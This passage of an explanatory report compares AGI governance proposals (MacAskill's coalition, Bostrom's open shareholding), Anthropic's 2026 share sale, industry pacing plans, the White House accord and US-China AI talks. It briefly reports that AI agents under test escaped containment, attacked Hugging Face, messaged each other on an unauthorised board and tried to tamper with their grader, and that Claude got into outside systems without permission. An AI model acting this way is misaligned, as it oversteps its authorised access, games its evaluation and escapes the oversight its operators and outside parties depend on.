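| Later buyers | 23% together | Pay for their shares; only countries vote |
| Countries that keep the rules | 10% together | Free; half divided equally by country, half by population |

Most decisions need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. Major ones, such as when to release a model or what values to train into it, need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. The United States or any four founders could therefore block a major decision.

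The requirement that the founders agree may be the only real limit on American power. Company-owned shares carry no votes. If only the founders voted, the United States would have 52 of 67 votes, or 78 percent, which is more than two-thirds. MacAskill's draft treaty includes the two-thirds vote but omits the founders' agreement, so the United States might be able to make even the most important decisions alone.

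Members would stop training runs above 10²⁷ FLOP unless the project approved them and inspectors could check that the resulting model wouldn't do much to automate AI research. This limit is a thousand times higher than the threshold for MIRI's ban. A cluster of 100,000 H100s would need nearly four months to reach it.

The project would hire one or more existing companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, and pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than they could otherwise afford. MacAskill accepts that this would bring AGI sooner, but thinks the tradeoff is worthwhile because a project far ahead of its rivals could pause for months at a dangerous moment without losing its lead.

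Much of the design is meant to stop the United States from seizing the project once it succeeds. Half the data centres would be on American soil and half in other founding countries, and the leaders of every founding country would have access to switches that shut the data centres down. If the technology allows, the founders would also encrypt the trained model and each keep a piece of the key. One way to do this is Shamir's secret sharing, which encodes the key in a curve that can be reconstructed only from a set number of its points. Each founder would hold one point. Any six of the nine could together recover the key, while five would learn nothing about it.

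These safeguards have weaknesses. MacAskill admits in a footnote to the newsletter version, Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, that the United States might not accept the off-switches. He suggests a milder alternative in which each founder owns some of the chips and can destroy only those. The divided key also protects stored copies of a model better than a model in use, because a computer has to decrypt a model to run it.

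A country outside the project would be in good standing if it stayed below the training limit and didn't attack members. It could then buy access to the project's models, trade in AI products and receive part of the profits. Members would also promise not to use AI to violate its sovereignty. Countries that broke the rules would lose all AI-related trade.

### MacAskill's comparison and his doubts

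MacAskill compares his coalition with three other ways to develop AGI:

| Alternative | Advantages of the coalition | Disadvantages of the coalition |
|---|---|---|
| A project run by the US government | Limits any one country's power; seems more legitimate; more likely to share benefits; may have a larger lead | More bureaucracy; secrets may be harder to keep |
| Private companies under regulation | More likely to end the race; may have better security | Could concentrate power and reduce innovation |
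| A project led by the United Nations | More feasible; fewer concessions to authoritarian states; less risk of deadlock | Less legitimate; less likely to include China |

He tentatively concludes that the coalition is the best feasible option. He worries that such an unusual institution might make poor decisions, and that it would concentrate power more than well-regulated companies would. In the newsletter version, he says he has become more hesitant since first writing the proposal. He now thinks it more likely that AI improving its own software will have only a muted effect, and that ordinary commercial incentives will solve alignment. Both changes weaken the case for a monopoly, because its main benefit is time to pause during a sudden burst of progress.

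The United States would have several reasons to join. Allies would share the costs, contribute researchers and give the project priority for chips. They could also make threats. The Netherlands, for example, could threaten to withhold the machines that print the finest circuits. MacAskill thinks how far each side would go depends on what American leaders expect. If they see AI as another technology like electricity, which he considers more likely, cost-sharing will matter most to them. If they expect a sudden jump to superintelligence, they may accept much larger concessions to secure it, and frightened allies may make more extreme threats.

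Supporters of a "CERN for AI" would instead model the project on the European physics laboratory that built the Large Hadron Collider. In the research-only version, governments would fund a joint laboratory for AI safety. It would not need a monopoly, so countries could agree to it more easily, but companies would keep racing. In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, Bostrom (2025) considers a more ambitious version that would build advanced AI itself. He doubts that a laboratory with staff from all over the world could keep its models secret or match the speed of a company.

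### Shares that anyone can buy

In Bostrom's own model, existing companies would develop AGI under the laws of their home country, probably the United States, and sell shares to people, pension funds and governments around the world. Even rival governments could invest, perhaps up to 20 percent per country. The American government would still set safety rules and could stop a dangerous product, but it would promise not to nationalise the companies, force foreigners to sell or impose punitive taxes.

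The model could work with several competing companies or with one that the government protects from competition, and Bostrom doesn't choose between them. A single company could slow down without a domestic rival overtaking it. With several companies, open ownership would do little to end the race, and safety would depend on regulation.

Shares could carry different numbers of votes. In Bostrom's illustration, a Class A share has one vote, a Class B share has 10 and a Class C share has 1,000. Anyone could buy Class A shares, while Class B and Class C shares might go only to founders or to citizens of countries that accept common safety rules. Such a system can give the owners of a small fraction of the shares most of the votes. If 1 percent of the shares were Class C and the rest Class A, the owners of that 1 percent would have 91 percent of the votes.

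Bostrom argues that open shareholding would still spread income and influence more widely than an American government project, which would exclude 95.8 percent of the world's people. He compares the two using the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality from 0, where everyone has the same amount, to nearly 1, where one person has everything. If every American had an equal stake in a national project and nobody else had any, the coefficient would be about 0.96. He estimates that it is 0.90 to 0.92 for worldwide share ownership.

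This is a small difference, and the comparison favours open shareholding because shares in general are much more widely owned than shares in a young AI company, where founders and early investors hold most of them. The coefficient is also a poor measure of influence if some shares carry more votes than others. Bostrom adds that governments would tax the profits and spend some of the money on people who own no shares. But he concedes that most of the taxes the company itself pays would go to its home country, which gives other countries a reason to prefer something like Intelsat.

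His case for feasibility is stronger. Company law and property rights are older and better tested than any new institution. Private investors would provide much of the money, and existing AI companies would resist this model less than a government takeover.

Wide ownership would also help protect the companies from seizure. Bostrom thinks governments may be tempted to seize an AGI company because it could have enormous profits and few employees to defend it. If influential people in many countries owned shares, they would lose money in a seizure and so have reason to oppose it. The company could also put data centres abroad, or set them to run only while enough countries kept sending them signed messages. This resembles MacAskill's off-switches, except that it protects investors as well as governments.

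In a preamble to a later version, Bostrom calls the model "basically the status quo" and says he is putting it forward so that people can compare it with the alternatives, not out of strong conviction.

### What Anthropic sold

Anthropic tested part of this model in November 2026, when it first sold shares to the public. It offered 980 million shares at $83 each, for about $81 billion. The banks running the sale then used an option to buy 147 million more, which Anthropic says brought the total to $93.5 billion. Seven business partners, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, also bought $26 billion of nonvoting shares.

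The public got a small part of the company. At an earlier price of $78, Anthropic would have been worth about $1.02 trillion, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026), which implies 13.1 billion shares. Anthropic then enlarged the offering by 155 million shares to 980 million, about 7.4 percent of the company, or 8.4 percent with the extra shares for the banks. Many reports instead valued the company at about $1.5 trillion, which includes employees' stock options and shares reserved for future grants, according to Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic IPO Prices At $83, Raises A Record $107 Billion* (2026). By that measure, the $81 billion bought 5.4 percent.

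Small investors could buy at the offering price in the United States and 14 other countries: Australia, Canada, Japan, Switzerland, Britain and nine more in Europe. These 15 countries have about a tenth of the world's population. Infobae's *Anthropic permitirá a pequeños inversores de Estados Unidos y otros 14 países* (2026) reports that Anthropic was considering reserving 15 to 20 percent of the offering for them. Even 20 percent of the original 980 million shares would be about 1.5 percent of the company. Brokers could add their own conditions, and Fidelity reportedly required at least $25,000 in qualifying assets. People elsewhere had to wait until trading began on November 19. They included investors in India, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO country-wise broker list across markets*.

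Buyers in the November offering got an even smaller share of the votes than of the company. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), each Class A share, the kind sold to the public, carries one vote. But a company owned by seven founders holds a single Class F share with 50.1 percent of the votes on general shareholder matters. Class A shareholders split the other 49.9 percent, and many of their shares belong to founders, employees and earlier investors. The shares in the offering therefore carry about 5 percent of the total vote.

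Anthropic's seven founders have much more power than their stake alone would give them. Their holdings, as listed in Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, total about 1.7 billion shares, including some stock options, or 13 percent of the company. Any four of the founders can decide how to use the Class F share, according to Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live*. Anthropic tells buyers of Class A shares that they can't change the outcome "regardless of how they vote".

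A separate Long-Term Benefit Trust elects most of Anthropic's board. Its trustees are supposed to have no financial interest in the company and to help balance profit against the public good. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the founders and employees can overrule the trust if they act together.

The sale supports Bostrom's view that private investors can finance advanced AI, and it weakens one of MacAskill's reasons for the United States to want partners. It was the largest initial public offering in history, and together with the private sale it raised about $118 billion for Anthropic before fees. But Observer reports that Anthropic has committed to $901 billion in purchases and leases, mostly for computing, so the new money covers about 13 percent. If a single training run costs $1 trillion by the end of the decade, as MacAskill thinks it may, governments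 could still help pay for it.

### Concentration of power

MacAskill wants to prevent any one country from controlling superintelligence, yet his project would give the United States a majority of the votes on ordinary decisions and a monopoly over the most advanced AI. He defends this as a concession needed to get the United States to join. He also expects a coalition to resist dictatorship better than a single democracy would, because each member would fear the others and insist on checks on their power.

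Those checks would have to work from the beginning. Like Intelsat, the project would start with interim rules, which members would replace within five years of reaching AGI or by 2045, whichever came first. The United States gave up its majority in Intelsat in 1973 because it had agreed to negotiate and still needed partners, but a country with superintelligence might not need them.

With several AI companies, no single one would have this much power, and Bostrom expects the government and the companies to restrain each other. He also warns that the law may be too slow if progress is very fast, and the outcome would then depend more on the people in charge, who at Anthropic could be four founders.

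Giving ordinary shareholders more power wouldn't necessarily make AI safer, because they receive the profits from faster development while everyone shares the risk. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* describes Anthropic's structure as a way to insulate the company from investor pressure so that it can pursue its mission. Bostrom answers that AGI would affect shareholders' lives as well as their dividends, so they would care about more than profit. His argument seems more convincing for a disaster that harms everyone than for one that mostly harms people in countries with few shareholders.

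### China

Both proposals leave room for China but offer it little control. China could buy some of the 23 percent that MacAskill sets aside for later members, but even all of it wouldn't let China block a major decision alone. In return, it would have to stop its largest training runs or have the project approve them. Beijing could easily see this as a way to lock in the American lead, which was the Soviet objection to the Baruch Plan. MacAskill acknowledges that leaving China out could lead to racing or conflict. A coalition that openly sought a monopoly would also be an obvious target for the sabotage that Hendrycks and his co-authors expect.

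Under Bostrom's model, Chinese investors could share the profits without their government giving up anything. But he admits this wouldn't persuade China to abandon its own projects, because the United States could still refuse to sell China the best AI. At most, sharing the profits might make China race less urgently. The American government can also block foreign investments on security grounds, and China wasn't among the countries where Anthropic offered shares to small investors.

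Bostrom thinks that if the danger became overwhelmingly clear, rivals might stop their own work and rely on a company in which they owned shares. He concedes that they might do this more readily for a joint project between governments. This is an advantage of MacAskill's approach, though the project would probably have to offer China better terms than his draft does.

### People without savings

For people with no savings, the right to buy shares is worth very little. If Anthropic were divided equally among the world's 8.2 billion people, each person's part would be about 1.6 shares, which cost roughly $135 at the offering price. Someone living on $3 a day would have to spend more than six weeks' income on them. Owners might also gain nothing until they sell at a higher price. Kahawatungu's *Anthropic S-1 IPO Filing* reports that Anthropic doesn't expect to pay a dividend in the foreseeable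 future.

Bostrom recognises that people in poor countries would have very little influence, but he argues they would have even less under an American government project. Charities, religious organisations and public wealth funds could buy shares for them. Anthropic is giving 5 percent of its shares to a Public Benefit Fund, according to Kahawatungu. At the offering price, these would be worth at least $55 billion. Whether the poor benefit depends on how the fund spends the money.

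MacAskill's project would pay countries that keep the rules, without requiring them to invest. If it made $1 trillion a year in profit and 190 countries qualified for the free 10 percent, Nigeria would receive about $1.7 billion, or $7 per person. Tuvalu, with about 10,000 people, would receive about $26,000 per person, because half of the money is divided equally among countries regardless of size. The United States would get $520 billion from its own shares, or about $1,500 per American, though the country would have paid for those shares. Although Nigeria's payment is small, it doesn't depend on anyone there having savings. But the money would go to the government, which might not pass it on.

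The ethical case for giving everyone a share is separate from the question of who should own the project. Bostrom points out that if AI brings enormous wealth, distributing even a tiny fraction of it through taxes or gifts could make everyone rich. He doesn't rely on this, because states and philanthropists might behave differently after such a large change.

### How soon each could start

Kennedy announced the satellite plan in May 1961, and the first Intelsat agreements followed in 1964. At the same pace, governments that began now would have an agreement around the end of 2029 and a working global system about five years later. Intelsat was quick for an international organisation, partly because the Americans negotiated with a small group and left the permanent terms for later. MacAskill's plan copies both methods. He doesn't expect governments to adopt it soon, but he wants a detailed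 design ready in case a crisis changes their minds.

Selling shares is much faster than forming a coalition of states. Anthropic published its registration statement on October 26, 2026, and trading began 24 days later. But the rest of Bostrom's model is harder to carry out. Protecting foreign investors through treaties, spreading votes widely or limiting development to one company would require new laws or agreements, and some of these could take as long as forming a coalition.

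Ownership by public shareholders hasn't removed the pressure to race. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's registration statement to mean that the company must automate AI research or lose to its competitors, and that it won't slow down unless the rest of the industry does too.

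## Slowing down together: the developers' pacing plan and the White House accord of 2026

In September 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed that the whole industry slow gains in AI capability, without halting development, so that safety work could keep up. He called this pacing, and the heads of three rival developers supported him the same day. By early December, the proposal had led to outside evaluators working inside Anthropic, a voluntary accord at the White House, and a delay of at least six weeks to one company's next model.

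### What changed minds in 2026

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gives two reasons for his proposal. One is that AI has advanced much faster since about the summer, mainly because it helps build its own successors. Anthropic reports that its engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025, but a company can write more code without making better models.

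METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, later provided stronger evidence. It studied Anthropic's internal data and interviewed staff between August and October. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though the figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed roughly 80 percent of the acceleration to the use of AI and was confident that faster growth in computing power hadn't caused it. In informal polls, employees guessed that the newest model let them work up to 12 times faster, which METR treated as very weak evidence. Researchers still used AI mainly as an assistant, so this was not yet full recursive self-improvement.

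Amodei's other reason was an accident at OpenAI in July. The company was testing the hacking skills of about 1,200 AI agents, programs that carry out tasks without constant supervision. The agents escaped from their test environment, and hundreds of them attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and code. *AI Pacing Agreements* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Holland & Knight, reports that they also exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unauthorised message board and tried to tamper with the system grading them. The damage was small, and OpenAI paused some of its training afterwards. Anthropic has since reported four cases in which Claude got into other organisations' systems without permission, and Meta has disclosed a similar testing incident.

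Amodei fears that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm, with aims as bad as those of the agents in July, could take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. *The vices and virtues of the AI giants* (2026), in the Italian newspaper Il Foglio, asks whether the world needs a global agreement to stop agents from escaping a badly configured test, and prefers certified test environments, quick reporting of incidents and full liability for negligence. Those measures fit what happened in July, but researchers quoted in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) think better security alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable.

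Some of the alarm came from inside the companies. In July, more than 1,000 employees of leading AI developers, along with Amodei, signed a petition asking the US government to help pace the automation of AI research. Jon Benton left Anthropic because he thought it invested too little in safety. Jacob Coxon, who had also worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic in the week of Amodei's essay and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who still works at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10 percent, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic CEO urges slower AI development as Altman, Musk rally behind call*. These are personal guesses, and insiders can be wrong about their own technology, but they know how the companies work.

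### Amodei's three steps

Amodei thinks a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, because models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous behaviour. Researchers can learn a great deal from current models. He believes that delaying critical levels of AI capability by a year or two could greatly reduce the risk if companies used the time for alignment research. His plan has three steps, which don't have to happen strictly in order.

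1. **Embedded evaluators.** Every frontier developer gives outside safety assessors continuing, employee-like access. They check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine how it trains models as well as the finished products. Amodei compares them to the government supervisors who work inside large banks.
2. **Coordination among democracies.** Developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of progress. For example, a model that can break into software at a certain rate might have to pass specific alignment tests before its developer could continue. Limits could also apply to training compute or to the use of AI in AI research.
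3. **Coordination with authoritarian states.** The United States and its allies seek an agreement with China and others, as far as they can verify compliance.

Anthropic committed to the first step immediately. Il Foglio considers this a credible signal of good faith, because evaluators cost money, threaten trade secrets and restrict what managers can do. Anthropic's support for the other two steps is weaker evidence, because they would also bind its competitors.

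Elon Musk, whose company makes the Grok models, wrote "Dario is right". OpenAI's Sam Altman also agreed and promised to admit evaluators. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said the direction was correct but the details needed work, according to Berkowitz (2026) in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*. President Trump rejected a slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins" (Alberto, *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*).

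Hassabis had published his own plan in July. He wants an industry-wide standards body that would test frontier models before release and could eventually coordinate a slowdown if the risks became severe, according to Business Standard's *From AI race to AI brakes*. A single body could apply the same tests to every company, whereas evaluators who negotiate with each company separately may end up with different access and rules.

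### The White House accord

On September 29, 17 days after Amodei's essay, Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Musk's xAI. The accord sets out four layers of control:

1. Each company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and use, especially for cyberattacks and for biological and chemical threats. It also makes sure that they don't hack into other systems.
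2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from the internal teams and the auditors.

The companies also promised to meet and develop common standards. The accord leaves open whether "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", according to the text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026).

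The accord contains no penalties. Trump called it morally binding and said AI firms should police themselves, according to Infosecurity Magazine. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord doesn't create a government-appointed auditor or require a particular testing method. All four layers concern how well a company controls its models, so a company could honour the whole accord and still develop them as fast as it can. Amodei signed it but called it only "a start".

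On the day of the signing, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Under the accord, a board committee would be more likely to hear such warnings, but the directors would still decide how to respond, and the government could not overrule them.

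### A proposed law and a speed limit

Two months after the first essay, there was still no agreement on what pacing meant in practice. On November 18, Leicht (2026) warned in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* that policymakers would turn to a flawed version unless supporters worked out how to implement it. On November 30, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposed five principles for a law covering companies at or near the frontier. The details below come mainly from a Japanese report on the essay, Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026).

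| Principle | What the law would require | What Anthropic does voluntarily |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Assessments before release and when training or internal use begins; public reports of serious incidents | Publishes risk reports |
| Testing and auditing | Tests by the government or approved outsiders; power to block training, internal use or release | Lets outside groups test models and review some of its risk assessments |
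| Embedded evaluators | Employee-like access for independent assessors | Has admitted six METR employees |
| Speed limit on self-improvement | A wait of about 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model may help improve the next; regulators could extend it | Is trying out a 14-day wait |
| Pacing | Power to block training or use if safety and security don't match a model's capability | Has delayed the next model's pretraining from November to January |

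Amodei wants federal law to set a minimum, with states free to go further in most areas. Companies that followed the rules would still be liable for harm caused by their negligence.

The speed limit, the newest part of the plan, would make a company wait before using a new model to develop a more capable one, so that people have time to examine it first. Under a 90-day wait, a company that finished a model on March 1 could not use it for capability research until May 30. In the meantime, its engineers could use the new model to look for security flaws or study alignment, and could continue capability research with the previous model.

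A fixed wait does little to slow development at an ordinary pace, but it limits runaway progress. With a 90-day wait, a company could go through at most about four generations a year in which each model helped to improve the next. The limit would be six with a 60-day wait and 26 with Anthropic's 14-day wait, so Anthropic's would matter only if progress became extraordinarily fast. Anthropic may lengthen its wait over time, Reuters reports in The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*.

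These waits also would not easily add up to the extra year or two that Amodei asked for in September. Even if all capability research stopped during each wait, a company would need four waits of 90 days, or 26 of 14 days, to lose a year. The law would have to define carefully what counts as a much stronger model, or companies could avoid the wait by improving their models in many small steps.

Postponing pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from large amounts of data, is a bigger sacrifice for Anthropic. The company says no safety incident prompted the delay. Anthropic has moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work, is moving more than 100 others, and has found and fixed over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Small-scale research continues. Anthropic says it will wait longer if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January. Six weeks is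 a little under half of the American lead over China on Raschka's measure, so the delay alone wouldn't use it up.

In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz supports much of the plan but doubts that its rules for risk reports would be effective, because a company could satisfy the law with a report that revealed little. He says Anthropic already keeps one safety framework for California's AI law and another that it actually uses. Representative Greg Casar, who wants to ban superintelligence, answered Amodei with "Blog posts are nice. Laws are better", according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026).

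### Whether competitors may agree to slow down

An agreement between rivals to slow down could break American competition law. Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat an agreement between competitors simply to limit output as illegal whatever their reasons, but if the restriction is part of a legitimate joint project, they weigh its benefits against the harm to competition.

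Holland & Knight warns that courts could treat a pacing agreement as a limit on output, and a safety argument would probably not be enough to defend it if they did. The legal risk depends on the agreement's wording and structure. Four companies that agreed to postpone their next models would take a much larger risk than four that shared the costs of safety research and set their own timetables. Existing law protects some joint research, but only partly.

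The companies' public statements have already led to a lawsuit. Stan (2026) reports in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that four consumers allege Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's company agreed to slow AI. Their complaint cites Amodei's view that coordination on pace would need an antitrust waiver and Altman's remark that OpenAI wouldn't wait for one. Public agreement with an essay falls short of a contract to restrict output, but the case gives company lawyers a reason to discourage closer coordination.

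The Trump administration has shown little sympathy for an exemption. Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson said that, in his personal opinion, "everyone should be deeply suspicious" when companies ask for one while lobbying for new regulations. Koenig (2026) reports in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* that by October AI companies had asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption, and the administration was calling the request "moat-digging".

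Developers may not need an antitrust waiver for much of their work together on safety. OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, said his company had been discussing safety with Anthropic and Google for weeks and needed no waiver to do so, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. Antitrust authorities have also previously said that companies may share information about cybersecurity. The antitrust lawyer Evan Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, thinks existing law leaves more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. These arguments apply much better to sharing research and warnings than to a common limit on speed, which Amodei most needs for pacing. A law imposing the same limit on every developer would remove the need for a private agreement, and his second essay concentrates on such a law.

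### Sacks's reply and the companies' interests

David Sacks, Trump's adviser, objects that the companies need nobody's permission to slow down. In a post that appears in Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (2026), he told them to "go ahead", called Anthropic and OpenAI a duopoly at the frontier, and said they should stop pretending to need an antitrust exemption or a new approval process. If they raced on while demanding regulation, he would take it as an attempt to use the rules against competitors.

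Sacks is right that a company may delay its own model, as Anthropic has now done without a waiver or a new law. But he also told the two companies that the easiest way to avoid superintelligence was to "agree not to build it", and competition law may forbid such an agreement. Acting separately is legal but probably achieves much less, judging by Gan's model.

Commercial interest makes it hard to rely on voluntary restraint for long. Karpf (2026), a long-standing critic of technology executives, grants in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Amodei may be sincere and agrees with him that commercial pressure makes the risks worse. But he points out that Anthropic was winning the race at the time and preparing to sell shares. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he adds that Amodei was not worried enough to delay the sale. OpenAI postponed its listing until at least 2027 because,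 Altman said, it had too much safety work to do. METR's finding that Anthropic's progress had doubled in speed also fits Karpf's doubts, although METR finished collecting its data in October, before the pretraining delay.

Other critics see an attempt to shut out competitors. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* argues that only large, established companies could afford to comply with heavy regulation. Aidan Gomez, a co-founder of the Canadian AI company Cohere, objects to letting a few companies with similar commercial interests write the rules "behind an antitrust waiver". The objection is weaker against the November plan, which would apply only to developers at or near the frontier. A waiting period would also burden the leading companies more than those behind them, since it applies to companies with new frontier models. But a newcomer that caught up would face the same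 obligations with less money, and might find outside audits the hardest to afford.

Amodei himself says nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution. This is the best answer to Sacks. A company that slows down voluntarily this year can change its mind next year if a rival pulls ahead, but a law would still bind it.

### What the evaluators have received

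Amodei promised evaluators desks, badges, company laptops and permissions mostly comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. By October 15, six METR employees had office space, company hardware and roughly that level of access, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. The last restriction could matter for safety, since a model's design may affect how easily people can monitor it.

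Anthropic can't veto METR's findings on risks, incidents and company practices. It can require narrow redactions, but METR can object to them publicly without revealing the redacted material. These terms are better than what the companies first offered. Reuters had reported days earlier that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what reviewers could publish.

Other evaluators have less freedom. Anthropic is setting up three tiers of access, and METR is in the highest. The lowest includes SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological threats. SecureBio is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report and needs the company's approval to publish. Evaluators in the middle tier will see more than SecureBio does and can publish without approval, subject to redactions.

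Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most useful for the conclusions of its report on the speed of Anthropic's progress. "We redacted a lot," wrote the company's co-founder Sam McCandlish, who argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). The second reason is a serious one for anybody who wants to slow AI down, but the redactions mean that readers have to trust METR's judgment more than they should. McCandlish says this study began well before the embedded evaluators arrived and is separate from their work, so their reports may be more open.

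Independence is another concern, because the companies choose their own evaluators. METR is funded by donations and accepts no payment for its work, though AI companies give it free use of their models, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. The American Conservative alleges that METR gets part of its funding from Open Philanthropy, whose co-founder Holden Karnofsky works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Amodei's sister Daniela. It also reports that Anthropic is paying $1 billion over five years to the consulting firm Accenture, whose AI business is another of Anthropic's evaluators. Such a contract would give Accenture a reason not to displease Anthropic.

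The comparison with banking also leaves out the power to punish. Karpf points out that bank supervisors have an effect because the government can impose serious penalties on a bank that ignores them. METR can publish a warning, which may embarrass Anthropic or alarm its investors, but it can't stop a training run the way the authorities could under Amodei's proposed law.

### A request for restraint from the state

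In early December 2026, the US National Security Agency (NSA) asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their research on cryptography, the mathematics that protects bank payments and private messages. Under the request, any further work would go to a small team coordinating with the agency. The New York Times first reported the story, according to Digg's *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports* (2026). The companies had themselves told the government about weaknesses they had found.

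The *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026), published on December 5, said that the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public. The companies had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks, but they didn't announce a pause.

This request was much narrower than Amodei's plan and concerned a more specific danger, but it shows that a government opposed to a general slowdown may still want one where its own security is at stake. The NSA breaks foreign codes as well as protecting American ones, so a weakness known only to the agency and two companies could be valuable to it. The public would have trouble telling whether secrecy was protecting them or helping the agency to spy.

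The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser favours careful disclosure but opposes slowing the research. In *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (2026), she argues that nobody can assume such discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. If others are likely to find the same weaknesses soon, a pause would also leave less time to replace the vulnerable codes.

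## The talks between the United States and China in 2026

The last step of Amodei's pacing plan is an agreement with China. By December 2026, the United States and China had agreed in writing only to a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for warning each other about serious incidents. American officials also spoke of "joint guardrails" and of keeping people involved in military decisions, but did not explain how either would work.

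### The first attempt, in 2024

President Biden and President Xi Jinping agreed at a summit in Woodside, California, in November 2023 that their experts should discuss the risks of advanced AI. The experts met in Geneva on May 14, 2024. According to Geopolitechs, China's delegation included its science, planning and industry ministries and its internet regulator, but was led by the head of the foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania. A year later, China sent the head of the foreign ministry's arms control department to a similar dialogue with Britain (Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2025). Beijing may have seen the Geneva meeting as mainly about relations with Washington.

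China-US Focus reported that the meeting ended without decisions or a joint statement. Four people who attended told the Los Angeles Times that the Chinese side dismissed the danger of runaway AI as academic and soon turned to American export controls. Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, said Chinese officials view any American proposal to limit a technology "as being a trap". Project Syndicate says the Americans raised concerns only about China's actual and potential misuse of AI and wanted to keep the talks separate from other disputes, but for China the export controls were the main dispute.

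Six months later, in Peru, the two countries agreed to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons. This was easy to promise, since neither government was known to want a machine deciding on a nuclear strike, and neither can inspect the other's command systems to check compliance. Sullivan valued the agreement mainly as a precedent, "a breaking of the seal". He advised the incoming Trump team to continue the talks, but they didn't seem very interested.

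### The revival after Mythos

In the spring of 2026, the ability of Anthropic's Mythos model to break into computer systems alarmed both governments, and American officials began quiet discussions about an emergency channel before Trump's visit to Beijing in May. But Aalok Mehta of the Center for Strategic and International Studies told the Los Angeles Times that almost no US policymakers wanted formal talks with China on AI governance, because they saw a winner-take-all race.

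The summit's main products were boards for managing trade and investment. CFR's *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing* says the trade board left AI, advanced chips and export controls "outside the room". The leaders did discuss AI, but American and Chinese officials described the result differently. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries would set up a protocol on best practices to keep powerful models away from "nonstate actors", such as terrorists and criminals, according to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*. On May 19 a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, confirmed an agreement to start an intergovernmental dialogue, according to The Standard's *China, US should work together to promote AI development, governance*. He said the countries should work together on the development of AI as well as its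 governance, a goal broad enough to include China's access to technology.

### The written agreement of September

The officials who handle trade also prepared the AI agreement. Bessent said in mid-September that he was open to discussing "shared risks", Curi and Caputo (2026) reported in *Scoop*. On September 20 he met Vice-Premier He Lifeng in New York for economic talks that also covered AI, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). Xi then made a state visit to Washington from September 23 to 25.

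Each government then published its own list of results. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists AI seventh of eight items. In three sentences, the item establishes a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" on risks and benefits, schedules the next exchange for November 2026, and provides for a bilateral channel for AI incidents. The word "next" suggests that Beijing counted the New York talks as the first exchange.

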